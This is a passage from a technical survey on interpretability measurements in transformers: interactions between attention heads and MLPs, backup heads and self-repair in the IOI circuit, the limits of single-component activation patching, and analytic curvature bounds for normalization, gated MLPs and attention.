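| Negative Name Mover L10H7 | S-Inhibition head L8H6 | −1.25 | −0.62 | −0.63 |
| Negative Name Mover L11H10 | S-Inhibition head L8H6 | −0.83 | −0.41 | −0.42 |

L10H2 behaves as a backup should, with little effect until the Name Movers are removed. But three other documented backups, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, have interactions of at most 0.02 with the Name Movers. They act like Name Movers, and each has about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are present.

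A negative interaction can come from a chain, in which a later head depends on an earlier one, as well as from a backup. The last two rows show such a chain. The Negative Name Movers depend on information from L8H6, and removing L8H6 halves the harm they do. The S-Inhibition heads depend in a similar way on the heads that detect the repeated name, but all 36 interactions between those two groups are positive, from 0.004 to 0.503. The signs differ because the Negative Name Movers hurt the model's performance, while the S-Inhibition heads help it.

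### Backup heads and self-repair

Self-repair is a network's tendency to compensate for a missing component. Gong and colleagues measured its effect on additivity by setting head outputs to zero on IOI prompts, where the intact network's logit difference averaged 2.57. The last column below is the sum of all interactions within the deleted set.

| Heads deleted | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop | Total interaction |
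|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | +0.02 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | +0.07 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | −0.63 |

Random sets of the same size were approximately additive, as are the Name Movers among themselves and the backups among themselves. The large departure from additivity appears only when both groups are missing. If each group counts as one perturbation, the interaction between them is 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72.

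Testing one backup at a time would reveal only part of this interaction. Deleting a single backup lowers the logit difference by 0.046 on average, or by 0.102 if the Name Movers are already gone. Summed over the eight backups, the difference between these effects gives an interaction of about −0.45. The remaining −0.27, roughly, arises only when at least two backups are missing together with the Name Movers. A researcher who tested the 11 heads individually would have little reason to suspect an interaction, because the backups have small effects in the intact model.

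Under self-repair, the interaction also differs from the frozen-activation gap. The three Name Mover heads directly contribute 2.52 logits to the intact logit difference. Deleting them would reduce the difference almost to zero if every other component's output and the final normalization scale stayed fixed. It actually falls to 2.29, a gap of about +2.2, although the three heads barely interact with one another. The same calculation gives a gap of about +0.3 for the backup heads. The joint gap for all 11 heads is about +1.8, the sum of these two gaps and the interaction of −0.7.

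The documented backups supply only about half of the compensation. When the Name Movers are removed, the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and that of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to 0.39. Those 133 heads include the Negative Name Movers, whose weakening probably explains part of the second rise, since one of them, L10H7, goes from lowering the logit difference to raising it. When Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

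As the Name Movers' outputs shrink to zero in four equal steps, the average effect of deleting one backup rises from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are almost equal, so the mixed derivative changes little, at least on average over heads and prompts. In this case, a measurement with slightly weakened Name Movers would have predicted the interaction quite well for when they are fully deleted.

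Most of the interaction has a source other than rescaling by later normalizations, although that rescaling could in principle produce the whole pattern. When Gong and colleagues held all normalization scales at their original values, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effect, which they measured by the shift in the output distribution.

Which heads are deleted also matters more than how much the deletion disturbs the network. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues selected the 16 most similar to the Name Movers in depth, damage to the task and effect on the output distribution. After deleting each set, they ranked all other heads by how much their effect grew. The ranking separated the documented backups from other heads with a score of about 0.94 for the real Name Movers and 0.40 on average for the substitute sets, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

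There is less evidence outside this circuit. The growth in a head's effect correlated with the amount of repair it carried in 11 of 12 further tests involving four kinds of heads, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Heads and MLPs in other models

In the small transformers where Khemais measured a median cross-layer remainder of 0.59 logits, the remainder and the same-block terms often offset each other. The sum of the same-block terms exceeded the joint gap in 57% of the 1,440 measurements, and the remainder exceeded it in 63%.

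Cancellation was strongest for two heads in different layers. In a set of a head, the MLP of its own block and a head in the next layer, the same-block terms and the joint gap were much closer in size, with medians of 0.21 and 0.37 logits. These interactions arose even though Khemais ablated only part of each component, removing at most four directions from a head's output and eight from an MLP's.

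He also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was not trained for the purpose. For each of five pairs of IOI prompts, he searched for up to six components that together restored the correct answer when patched. Three of the circuits contained both a head and an MLP. In each of these, he took the first head and the first MLP that the search had found and deleted them separately and together.

| Names in the prompt | Earlier component | Later component | Interaction relative to the single effects |
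|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah and Tom | Head in layer 19 | MLP in layer 22 | 0.066 |
| Mary and John | MLP in layer 22 or 23 | Head in layer 25 | 0.124 |
| Alice and Bob | MLP in layer 22 or 23 | Head in layer 25 | 0.327 |

The last column divides the size of the interaction by the combined size of the two separate effects. For Sarah and Tom, the two separate drops add up to about 1.8 logits and the joint drop is slightly smaller, giving an interaction of +0.117 logits. Adding the separate effects would be reasonable for many purposes here, but for Alice and Bob it would be wrong by a third. These results show that interactions in a larger model can be substantial, but not how large they typically are, because each row uses only one prompt pair and the choice of components was arbitrary.

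### What patching one component at a time can miss

All these measurements required removing two components at once. Most patching studies change only one at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains why even a large amount of data from such studies can leave an interaction undetermined.

Suppose component A feeds component B, and let $a$ and $b$ be their outputs, each a single number. A researcher who patches A lets B recompute, so $b$ takes whatever value the network assigns to it. A researcher who patches B leaves A at its original value $a_0$. The experiment therefore reaches only two lines in the plane of possible values. If B computes $b = ma + c$, the expression

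$$g = (a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

is zero on both lines. Adding any multiple of $g$ to a formula for the readout leaves every prediction about single patches unchanged.

For example, suppose both outputs are 0 in the original run and B copies A, so $b=a$. The two formulas below agree when only one output is patched and disagree elsewhere.

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $a+b$ | $a+b+5a(b-a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
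| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A, hold B at its original output | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

More single patches of the same kind don't help, because they all lie on the same two lines. Kadu and colleagues show that when the readout is a cubic polynomial in the components' outputs, single patches leave 3 of the 10 dimensions of possible formulas undetermined for two components, and 40 of 56 for five. These counts assume straight-line connections. If A's output reaches B through a normalization, only polynomials of degree five or higher can go undetected, and if it passes through a softmax, no polynomial can.

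Connections in real models are never exactly straight, so single patches always provide some information about $g$. Kadu and colleagues measured how much in 185 runs, each with a pair of attention layers, on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They reduced each layer's output to one number, its component along the direction separating the two candidate answers. In 171 of the 185 runs, the mean square of $g$ was more than ten times larger over the states that joint patching reached than over those that single patches reached.

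Some randomly chosen cubic polynomials also reach a factor of ten, so a better test is to compare $g$ with 200 random polynomials in the same run. It exceeded 95% of them in 180 runs. The simpler product $(a-a_0)(b-b_0)$, which ignores the connection between the components, passed the factor of ten in 144 runs. The advantage of joint patching was also smaller where A strongly influenced B (median factor 39) than where it hardly did (median factor 874). Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after inspecting the runs. It concerns only how visible an interaction would be if it existed, so the interaction's size has to be measured separately.

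### The four-point transport test

Suppose a researcher has measured the effect of a Name Mover in the intact model and wants to use the same number after changing an S-Inhibition head. To test whether the effect carries over, or transports, Kadu and colleagues force the outputs of both heads. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the readout when the S-Inhibition head outputs $u$ and the Name Mover outputs $v$, with 0 standing for a head's original output. The transport contrast is

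$$T = Y(u,v)-Y(u,0)-Y(0,v)+Y(0,0).$$

The interaction is zero if the Name Mover's effect is the same whether or not the S-Inhibition head is changed. Computing the first two terms requires two runs that single patching doesn't provide, one with both heads changed and one with the S-Inhibition head changed while the Name Mover stays at its original output.

The test paired each of four S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small with each of three Name Movers and ran the 12 pairs on three prompts. Of the 36 combinations of pair and prompt, 31 ran without error and had a readout that varied enough to analyse. Each was tested with 256 joint changes, which moved both heads' outputs towards their values on other prompts and sometimes beyond them. The median root mean square of $T$ was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. Single changes could produce larger contrasts, with the largest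 in each combination reaching a median of 17.4% of the typical effect and the largest overall about 0.30 logits.

Kadu and colleagues then registered two criteria and repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight templates. The root mean square had to stay below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect. All eight templates met both criteria, with medians between 0.52% and 0.88% of the range. The second criterion is stricter, but it is looser than it appears because the range in the first experiment was about 6.5 times the typical effect. At that ratio, 1% of the range would be about 6.5% of the typical effect.

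A planned comparison with early heads that have no known role in IOI was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to the computation's numerical noise. It is therefore unclear whether 2.62% is small or large for a pair of heads at these depths.

In the same experiment, a cubic formula fitted to the single-patch data mispredicted $T$ by a median of 7.45 logits, while predicting zero gave an error of 0.010. When joint runs are unavailable, assuming additivity can be much safer than estimating the interaction from data that barely constrain it.

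### Why large and small interactions occur in one circuit

A contrast of 0.007 logits for one connection and an interaction of −2.281 for one of the Name Movers on that connection seem hard to reconcile. Much of the difference comes from what the experiments hold fixed. In an ordinary double difference, the run that changes only the S-Inhibition head lets the Name Mover recompute. If $b(u)$ is the output it then produces, the ordinary interaction is

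$$I = T + \big[\,Y(u,0)-Y(u,b(u))\,\big].$$

The transport test omits the bracket, which is the effect of preventing the Name Mover from responding. In the two-layer example where the second layer adds the square of the stream, forcing the outputs gives readouts of 6, 5, 2 and 1, so the contrast is 1 − 5 − 2 + 6 = 0. The ordinary interaction is 3, all of it from the bracket. In the mixed derivative, forcing the output removes the term from the changing write-in and leaves only the term from later curvature.

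For this connection, the omitted part is probably the important one, because the S-Inhibition heads work by changing what the Name Movers attend to and therefore what they write. Kadu and colleagues state that their test does not cover this route. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let the Negative Name Movers recompute and found that removing one S-Inhibition head halved the Negative Name Movers' effect, which indicates how large such an influence can be. The heads and prompts differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with a readout that combines fixed outputs almost additively while the outputs themselves depend strongly on earlier heads.

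The experiments also differ in the size of the changes they make. The interaction of −2.281 is between L9H9 and everything that bypasses it, including the whole incoming stream, which switches from one prompt to another. The transport test changes a single S-Inhibition head and leaves the rest of the prompt's information in place. For two fixed changes, the curvature bound is proportional to the product of their sizes, so a much smaller second change should usually produce a much smaller interaction.

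Redundancy explains the remaining contrast, between sets of similar size. The Name Movers have a total interaction of +0.02 among themselves and −0.72 with the backups. Deleting some of the heads that can supply the correct name has little effect as long as others can take over, but a much larger effect when the replacements are missing too. A random set rarely contains both the heads that normally do a job and the heads that would replace them, so most random sets look additive.

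This is a problem for any bound that depends only on the sizes of two changes and the largest curvature between them, because such a bound has the same value for all changes of the same size at the same places in the network. If it is valid for the Name Movers and their backups, it must be at least 0.72 logits, and it will be just as large for two unrelated groups of heads whose outputs have the same size. The substitute sets in the co-ablation experiment had about the same effect on the output as the Name Movers but did not activate the backups. Gong and colleagues matched them by that effect and not by the size of the write-ins, so the result is not conclusive. It does suggest that for a bound to be small for additive pairs, it must depend on the direction of the earlier change and how the later component responds to that direction.

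## What bounds the effect of an attention head on the MLP in its own block?

An attention head and the MLP in its own block are the simplest pair for which we can write the response as a function of the direction of the change. The MLP receives the head's output at the same token position, with only a normalization between them. In his first paper, Khemais proves a theorem about the frozen-activation gap for this pair. His second paper supplies a constant that the theorem leaves open.

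### The single-block theorem

Let $r$ be the stream after the attention part, $\eta$ the write-in that the ablation of a head removes, and $g(r)=\mathrm{MLP}(N(r))$ the vector that the MLP adds. The frozen prediction assumes that the MLP still adds $g(r)$. In the real network, the MLP reads a stream without the head's contribution and adds $g(r-\eta)$. At the output of the block, the gap is therefore

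$$\Delta = g(r-\eta)-g(r).$$

Now remove the write-in gradually, so that the stream is $r-t\eta$ with $t$ rising from 0 to 1. The MLP's output changes at the rate $-Dg(r-t\eta)\,\eta$, where $Dg$ is the Jacobian of $g$. Integrating this rate, and separating out the Jacobian at the intact stream, gives

$$\Delta=-Dg(r)\,\eta-R,\qquad R=\int_0^1\big[Dg(r-t\eta)-Dg(r)\big]\,\eta\,dt .$$

The Jacobian term $-Dg(r)\,\eta$ is what the gap would be if the normalization and the MLP responded linearly. The remainder $R$ collects everything due to curvature. If $\Lambda$ is a curvature constant for $g$ on the path from $r$ to $r-\eta$, the Jacobian at strength $t$ differs from the one at the start by at most $\Lambda t\|\eta\|$. Khemais replaces $t$ by its largest value, 1, and obtains $\|R\|\le\Lambda\|\eta\|^2$. Keeping $t$ inside the integral gains a factor of one half:

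$$\|R\|\le\int_0^1\Lambda t\,\|\eta\|^2\,dt=\tfrac12\Lambda\|\eta\|^2 .$$

*Refresh or Realize?* (2026) proves this sharper form for changes to a network's parameters, and the same proof works here. In the two-layer example, the first layer contributes 1 to a stream whose total is 2, and the second layer squares that total. The Jacobian is 4 and the remainder is −1, so the gap is −4 + 1 = −3. The curvature constant is 2, so the sharper form bounds the size of the remainder by 1, which is its actual size, while Khemais's version gives a bound of 2.

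Only the remainder is second order in the size of the perturbation, not the whole interaction, as Khemais describes it. Halving a small write-in cuts the remainder to about a quarter but only halves the Jacobian term, so the gap roughly halves. The Jacobian term also need not be small. *Chaos in reason* (2026) measured the Jacobian of the MLPs in a language model and found an operator norm above 1 in every layer. Averaged over all directions, the MLPs also stretched small changes in all but the first few layers. These measurements leave out the normalization in front of the MLP, which can shrink or enlarge a change before it reaches the MLP.

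If the block feeds a linear readout directly, the gap in the readout is the dot product of $\Delta$ with a fixed vector $w$, and

$$|\text{gap}|\le\|w\|\left(\|Dg(r)\,\eta\|+\tfrac12\Lambda\|\eta\|^2\right).$$

Any blocks that follow transform $\Delta$ further, and a bound must then include their gains.

Ablating only the MLP leaves no gap at the block's output. The head's write-in is intact, so $\eta=0$ and the MLP receives its usual input, which means the ablation removes exactly the vector that the frozen prediction subtracts.

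The theorem also gives the interaction between the head and the MLP. Deleting the whole MLP removes $g(r)$ if the head is intact and $g(r-\eta)$ if the head is missing. The double difference at the block's output is therefore $g(r)-g(r-\eta)=-\Delta$, which is also first order. Two heads of the same block, by contrast, make fixed changes $a$ and $b$ to the same stream vector, so the Jacobian terms cancel and the double difference in the MLP's output has length at most $\Lambda\|a\|\|b\|$. Two small write-ins therefore interact only weakly through the MLP, even if deleting either one noticeably changes the MLP's output.

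For one head on one prompt, running the MLP once more on $r-\eta$ gives the gap exactly. A formula for $\Lambda$ is useful because it can cover many heads or prompts at once and helps derive bounds that span several blocks.

### Derivatives of the normalization

Write root-mean-square normalization as $N(r)=\rho(r)\,\gamma\odot r$, with $\rho(r)=(\|r\|^2/d+\varepsilon)^{-1/2}$. The factor $\rho$ is the reciprocal of the typical size of an entry in the stream. When the stream changes in direction $u$, $\rho$ changes at the rate $-\rho^3\langle r,u\rangle/d$. The product rule then gives

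$$DN(r)\,u=\rho\,\gamma\odot\Big(u-\frac{\rho^2}{d}\langle r,u\rangle\,r\Big),\qquad \|DN(r)\|\le\gamma_{\max}\,\rho(r),$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value among the learned scales. A change perpendicular to the stream keeps its direction, apart from the learned scales, and shrinks or grows by the factor $\rho$. A small change along the stream almost disappears, because lengthening a vector has hardly any effect on its normalized version. Two heads whose write-ins have the same length can therefore affect the MLP quite differently, depending on how their write-ins point relative to the stream.

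Normalization acts on each token position separately, so the Jacobian for a whole sequence in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) has one such matrix per position and zeros everywhere else. The MLP also acts on each position separately, so studying a single position is enough here.

Differentiating once more in a direction $v$ gives the second derivative,

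$$D^2N(r)[u,v]=\frac{\rho^3}{d}\,\gamma\odot\Big(\frac{3\rho^2}{d}\langle r,u\rangle\langle r,v\rangle\,r-\langle u,v\rangle\,r-\langle r,u\rangle\,v-\langle r,v\rangle\,u\Big).$$

For unit vectors $u$ and $v$, Khemais bounds the four terms separately. Since $\rho\|r\|\le\sqrt d$, the first term contributes at most $3\gamma_{\max}\rho^2/\sqrt d$, and each of the other three at most a third of that. The total is

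$$\|D^2N(r)\|\le\frac{6\,\gamma_{\max}\,\rho(r)^2}{\sqrt d}.$$

The constant 6 is larger than necessary because the parts of these terms that point along the stream largely cancel. To see this, ignore $\varepsilon$ and let $e$ be the unit vector along $r$. Split each direction into a part along $e$ and a part perpendicular to it, $u=\alpha e+u_\perp$ and $v=\beta e+v_\perp$. The formula then simplifies to

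$$D^2N(r)[u,v]=-\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt d}\,\gamma\odot\big(\beta u_\perp+\alpha v_\perp+\langle u_\perp,v_\perp\rangle e\big).$$

Each of the three remaining terms has length at most 1, which reduces the constant to 3. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) obtain the same constant in *SimpleGPT*, a study of how normalization affects training stability. The three terms cannot all reach length 1 together, and the maximum length of their sum is $2/\sqrt3$, or about 1.15. This occurs when $u=v$ and two thirds of the squared length of $u$ is perpendicular to the stream. Khemais's bound is therefore at least 5.2 times the true maximum.

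Some models, including GPT-2, instead use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma$. Apart from $\varepsilon$ and a learned offset, this is RMS normalization of the centred vector, so the bounds above still hold with $1/\sigma$ in place of $\rho$. As the variance shrinks, the Jacobian grows at most like $1/\sigma$ and the second derivative at most like $1/\sigma^2$.

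Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Curvature Gap*, derive bounds for LayerNorm that grow much faster. They apply it to a matrix $X$ with one row of $n$ entries per token and leave out $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$. Their bound on the Jacobian is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}}+\frac{\|X\|^2}{\sqrt n\,\sigma_{\min}^3},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest standard deviation of any row. (The statement of their lemma defines it as the length of a centred row, but the proof uses it as a standard deviation.) Their bound on the second derivative contains a term that grows like $1/\sigma_{\min}^5$. If the variance of one row shrinks while the other rows stay large, both bounds increase steeply.

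LayerNorm is sensitive to low variance, but most of this growth comes from the method of proof. LayerNorm handles each row separately, and the exact norm of its Jacobian is $1/\sigma_{\min}$. The extra term appears because Petrov and colleagues add the norms of two matrices that partly cancel. For a single row of 768 entries with mean zero, their bound is about 29 times the exact value. One term in their bound on the second derivative also scales incorrectly. Doubling the input divides the second derivative by four but this term only by two, so the derivation needs correcting.

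Their exact formulas agree with automatic differentiation to a relative error of about $10^{-7}$, so these problems affect only the bounds. Their results for a whole block don't provide $\Lambda$, because the second derivatives are with respect to the weights, not the stream.

### Derivatives of the gated MLP

Many recent language models, including the Qwen model in Khemais's experiments, use a gated MLP,

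$$M(z)=W_2\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1z)\odot W_3z\big),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t)=\frac{t}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

The matrix $W_1$ produces the gates, $W_3$ produces the values that they multiply, and $W_2$ maps the products back to the stream. By the product rule, a change $u$ in the input has two effects, one through the gates and one through the values:

$$DM(z)\,u=W_2\big(\mathrm{SiLU}'(W_1z)\odot W_1u\odot W_3z+\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1z)\odot W_3u\big).$$

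The slope of SiLU never exceeds $s_1\approx1.0998$ in size, and its second derivative never exceeds $s_2=\tfrac12$, a value it reaches at 0. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) uses the slightly looser limit of 5/4 for the slope. Since $|\mathrm{SiLU}(t)|\le|t|$, the Jacobian satisfies

$$\|DM(z)\|\le(1+s_1)\,\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\,\|W_3\|\,\|z\| .$$

This bound grows with the size of the input because a gated MLP multiplies two functions of the same vector. Doubling a large input can roughly quadruple the output, so the MLP has no finite gain over all possible inputs.

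Differentiating again gives one term in which both changes act through the gates, and two in which one change acts through the gates and the other through the values. Together they give

$$\|D^2M(z)\|\le\|W_2\|\big(s_2\|W_1\|^2\|W_3\|\,\|z\|+2s_1\|W_1\|\,\|W_3\|\big).$$

The normalization removes the dependence on the size of the input. Its output has length at most $\sqrt d\,\gamma_{\max}$, however long the stream is. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) proves a general version of this result: if a map's Jacobian grows at most linearly with its input, the map has a finite gain once normalization comes first. For the gated MLP, combining the two Jacobian bounds gives

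$$\|Dg(r)\|\le(1+s_1)\sqrt d\,\gamma_{\max}^2\,\rho(r)\,\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\,\|W_3\| .$$

### The closed-form curvature constant

The chain rule for second derivatives combines the pieces:

$$D^2g(r)[u,v]=D^2M(N(r))\big[DN(r)u,\,DN(r)v\big]+DM(N(r))\,D^2N(r)[u,v].$$

One part is the MLP's own curvature, applied to the two changes after normalization has rescaled them. The other is the curvature of the normalization, passed on by the MLP's Jacobian. Inserting all the bounds gives Khemais's constant:

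$$\Lambda=\gamma_{\max}^2\,\rho^2\,\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\,\|W_3\|\,\big(6+8s_1+s_2\sqrt d\,\gamma_{\max}\|W_1\|\big).$$

The three operator norms limit how strongly the MLP can amplify a change. In the bracket, $2s_1$ accounts for one change acting on the gates while the other acts on the values. The normalization's curvature contributes $6+6s_1$. The last term comes from the curvature of SiLU and usually dominates in wide models, because it grows with the width of the stream and contains an extra factor of $\|W_1\|$.

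The factor $\rho^2$ appears because normalization divides both changes by the typical size of the stream's entries. If the stream's norm doubles and the write-in stays the same, the bound on the Jacobian halves and $\Lambda$ falls to a quarter. The write-in's size relative to the stream therefore matters more than its absolute size. Doubling the learned scales doubles the MLP's input and makes both bounds larger.

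The bound is valid only if it uses the largest value of $\rho$ on the path from $r$ to $r-\eta$, which occurs where the stream's norm is smallest. If the head's output makes up most of the stream, removing it can leave a vector with a very small norm and make $\Lambda$ very large. A constant valid for every input would have to use $\rho^2=1/\varepsilon$, which is a million for the common choice $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$.

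In this example, the stream has 64 entries of typical size 1, so its length is 8. All learned scales are 1, and each of the three matrices has operator norm 2. The table shows the bounds for write-ins a tenth and a twentieth as long as the stream.

| Length of the write-in | Bound on the Jacobian term | Bound on the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 108 | 72 |
| 0.4 | 54 | 16 |

These bounds are far too large to be useful, because they concern a vector that the MLP adds to a stream of length 8.

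For the longer write-in in this example, multiplying the largest value of the Jacobian bound on the path by the length of the write-in gives a bound of 119, which is tighter than the 108 + 72 = 180 from the two-part bound. This simpler calculation gives a tighter bound whenever one uses these closed forms for both parts, because the curvature constant overestimates how much the Jacobian can change along the path. The curvature constant is useful if researchers compute the Jacobian term exactly for the given write-in and need to bound only the remainder. They also need it for two heads of one block, where the Jacobian terms cancel.

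### Comparison with sampled curvature

Khemais compared both second-derivative bounds with numerical estimates in the five four-layer transformers from his synthetic recall task. He used random pairs of directions and stream vectors from real inputs. Neither bound failed in 1,200 samples. He notes that such a test can expose an algebraic error but cannot confirm that a bound is correct.

| Bound | Bound divided by the largest sampled value |
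|---|---|
| Second derivative of the normalization | 12.9 to 15.7 |
| Second derivative of normalization and MLP together | 650 to 2,400 |

These ratios may overstate how loose the bounds are. The streams have 64 dimensions, so a random unit vector typically has only an eighth of its length along any given direction, and random pairs are unlikely to line up with the directions of greatest curvature. For the normalization, the true ratio is at least 5.2, because the constant 6 is too large by that factor, and at most the measured 12.9 to 15.7. For the combined bound, a search for the worst directions would show how much of the factor of 650 or more comes from looseness in the bound.

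A better constant for the normalization would improve the combined bound only a little. In the numerical example, replacing 6 by 1.15 reduces the bracket from 22.8 to 12.6. More of the looseness probably comes from the MLP bounds. Multiplying three operator norms assumes that the directions one matrix stretches most are also the ones the others stretch most.

The entry-by-entry products also make the estimate looser. To bound them, Khemais replaces a vector's largest entry with the vector's length. The MLPs in these networks have 128 hidden units, so if the values are spread evenly, the largest entry is only about an eleventh of the length. The term with SiLU's second derivative involves two such replacements, which together can inflate it by a factor of up to 128. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* avoids part of this loss by using the largest entry for one of the factors.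 The length of a matrix's longest row limits that entry, and this length is never greater than the operator norm.

### Gaps in small trained networks

Khemais also measured gaps directly in these five networks. Each prompt lists three key-value pairs, followed by a marker and a displayed token. With marker A, the displayed token is the key to look up. With marker B, it is the key encoded by a fixed substitution, which the network must decode before looking up the key. The readout is the difference between the logits of the answers under these two readings.

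In most of the networks, activation patching identified two to four important components, each a head or an MLP. Khemais then ablated every non-empty subset of these components in each network, which gave 39 configurations. For each configuration, he recorded the largest gap between the edited network's readout and the frozen prediction, which treats the network as an additive model. He also recorded how often the two gave the same answer. Agreement tended to be lower when the gap was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across all configurations and −0.85 on the 25 that he had not used in his initial analysis.

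When only one component is ablated, the prediction patches that component and lets the rest of the network recompute, so it matches the edited network up to rounding error. The measured gap is therefore zero for both heads and MLPs, although the theorem does not imply a zero gap for heads. The correlation does not depend on these cases, since it was still −0.81 on the 14 new configurations with a nonzero gap.

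Khemais found a similar result on a second task, for which he trained a three-layer transformer to look up either the value for a key or the key for a value. The correlation was −0.90 across 15 configurations. He had to relax his criterion for important components to get that many, because the original one selected only two MLPs.

These correlations are less informative than they appear, because both quantities measure the error of the same prediction, and a larger error in the predicted readout will produce more wrong answers. The experiment also doesn't compare the measured gaps with the theorem's bound, and 18 of the 39 configurations span several layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. The experiment shows that the gap is a sensible measure of how badly the additive model fails, but not that one can predict the gap from the weights.

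Khemais also failed to find a usable threshold for the largest gap. In the first 14 configurations, the additive model passed two accuracy tests whenever the largest gap was below 6.78 logits and failed at least one whenever it was above 9.95, with no cases in between. Khemais applied the same rule to all 39 configurations with new inputs, and nine violated it. Seven had gaps in the previously empty range. The additive model passed with a gap as large as 10.41 logits and failed with one as small as 4.49. Three of the original 14 also changed sides when he measured them again. Khemais withdrew the threshold and claimed only that accuracy falls as the gap grows.

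In one network, ablating part of the MLP as well as part of a head reversed the error. With only part of the head's output removed, the network wrongly undid the substitution on 93% of prompts with marker A but answered 96.3% of those with marker B correctly. When Khemais also ablated part of the MLP in the same block, the network used the displayed token without undoing the substitution, which gave the wrong answer on 97.7% of prompts with marker B and the correct answer on 99.7% of those with marker A.

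In a figure caption, Khemais attributes the reversal to the MLP's response to the missing head, but his later measurements point instead to the contributions that the ablation removed. In the additive model, two ablations produce the same error if each removes the whole difference between the two formats and leaves the average readout of a matched pair of prompts unchanged. The joint ablation shifted that average, which was 4.2 logits from zero, by 6.3 logits. A shift of this size can reverse the sign of the readout even if the MLP doesn't respond to the head, so the reversal is not clear evidence of an interaction.

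## How far can attention amplify or bend a perturbation?

Two perturbed components usually have both attention sublayers and MLPs between them. A change from an earlier layer can alter both the values a head averages and the weight it gives each token. A bound on the interaction must therefore include the gain of every attention sublayer the change passes through, and the second derivative of every attention sublayer after the later perturbation.

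### Why the gain is infinite over all inputs

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. The argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the score between two tokens is their product. Take three tokens with the values 0, $s$ and $-s$. The token at 0 gives all three the same score, so its output is their average, 0. If it moves slightly above 0, its score with $s$ rises and its score with $-s$ falls, which shifts the average towards $s$. The output's rate of change at 0 is $(1+2s^2)/3$, which is 1 for $s=1$, 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$, and grows without limit as $s$ increases.

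In general, the problem term is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, and adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues proposed scoring tokens by distance instead of dot product, which gives a finite gain, but GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 use dot products.

Attention's gain is finite on any bounded set of inputs. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that a model's real inputs form a finite set, which is always bounded. Interaction bounds must also cover activations that no prompt would produce, since deletion and steering can produce them. Normalization keeps attention's inputs bounded in these cases too. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) note in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that attention receives normalized vectors whether a model normalizes before or after each part. With root-mean-square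 normalization, these vectors have length at most $R=\sqrt d\,\gamma_{\max}$, as in the MLP bounds.

Castin and colleagues suggest bounding normalization and attention together by applying their attention bounds to vectors of length 1. This bounds the response to a change in the normalized vector, so a bound for a change in the stream must also include the gain of the normalization.

### A change at an earlier token

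Let $u_i$ be the normalized vector at position $i$. A head at position $\tau$ computes a query $q=W_Qu_\tau$, keys $k_i=W_Ku_i$ and values $v_i=W_Vu_i$. The scores are $q^\top k_i/\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the dimension of $q$. As before, $p_i$ are the attention weights and $a=\sum_i p_iv_i$ is the head's output before multiplication by its output matrix.

A change in $u_j$ at an earlier position affects $a$ through the value $v_j$ and through the key $k_j$. The value enters the average with weight $p_j$. The key changes the score of token $j$, and raising that score by a small amount $\epsilon$ moves the average by $\epsilon\,p_j(v_j-a)$. Khemais adds the two effects to get the exact Jacobian,

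$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial u_j}=\underbrace{p_jW_V}_{\text{value path}}+\underbrace{p_j(v_j-a)\frac{q^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_h}}}_{\text{score path}} .$$

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens with values 4 and 0, so its output is 2. Raising the first token's value by 0.1 raises the output by 0.05. Raising the first token's score by 0.1 instead raises the output by about 0.1 × 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 0.1.

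Both paths are proportional to the attention weight, so small changes to a token that gets almost no attention have almost no effect. The score path also disappears when the token has all the attention, because then $v_j=a$. The score path responds to only one direction of the input, $W_K^\top q$, and always moves the output along one line, towards or away from $v_j$. The value path can respond to as many directions as the value has entries.

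Taking norms gives Khemais's local bound, which uses the activations of a real run:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial a}{\partial u_j}\right\|\le p_j\|W_V\|+p_j\|v_j-a\|\,\frac{\|W_K\|\,\|q\|}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

Replacing $\|W_K\|\|q\|$ by the length of the vector $W_K^\top q$ would make this tighter at almost no cost. Khemais's second bound replaces the activations by the largest values that normalization allows:

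$$\left\|\frac{\partial a}{\partial u_j}\right\|\le p_j\|W_V\|\left(1+\frac{2d\,\gamma_{\max}^2\|W_Q\|\|W_K\|}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

He calls it weight-only, although it still contains the attention weight $p_j$. Setting $p_j=1$ would make it depend on the weights alone.

### A change at the current token

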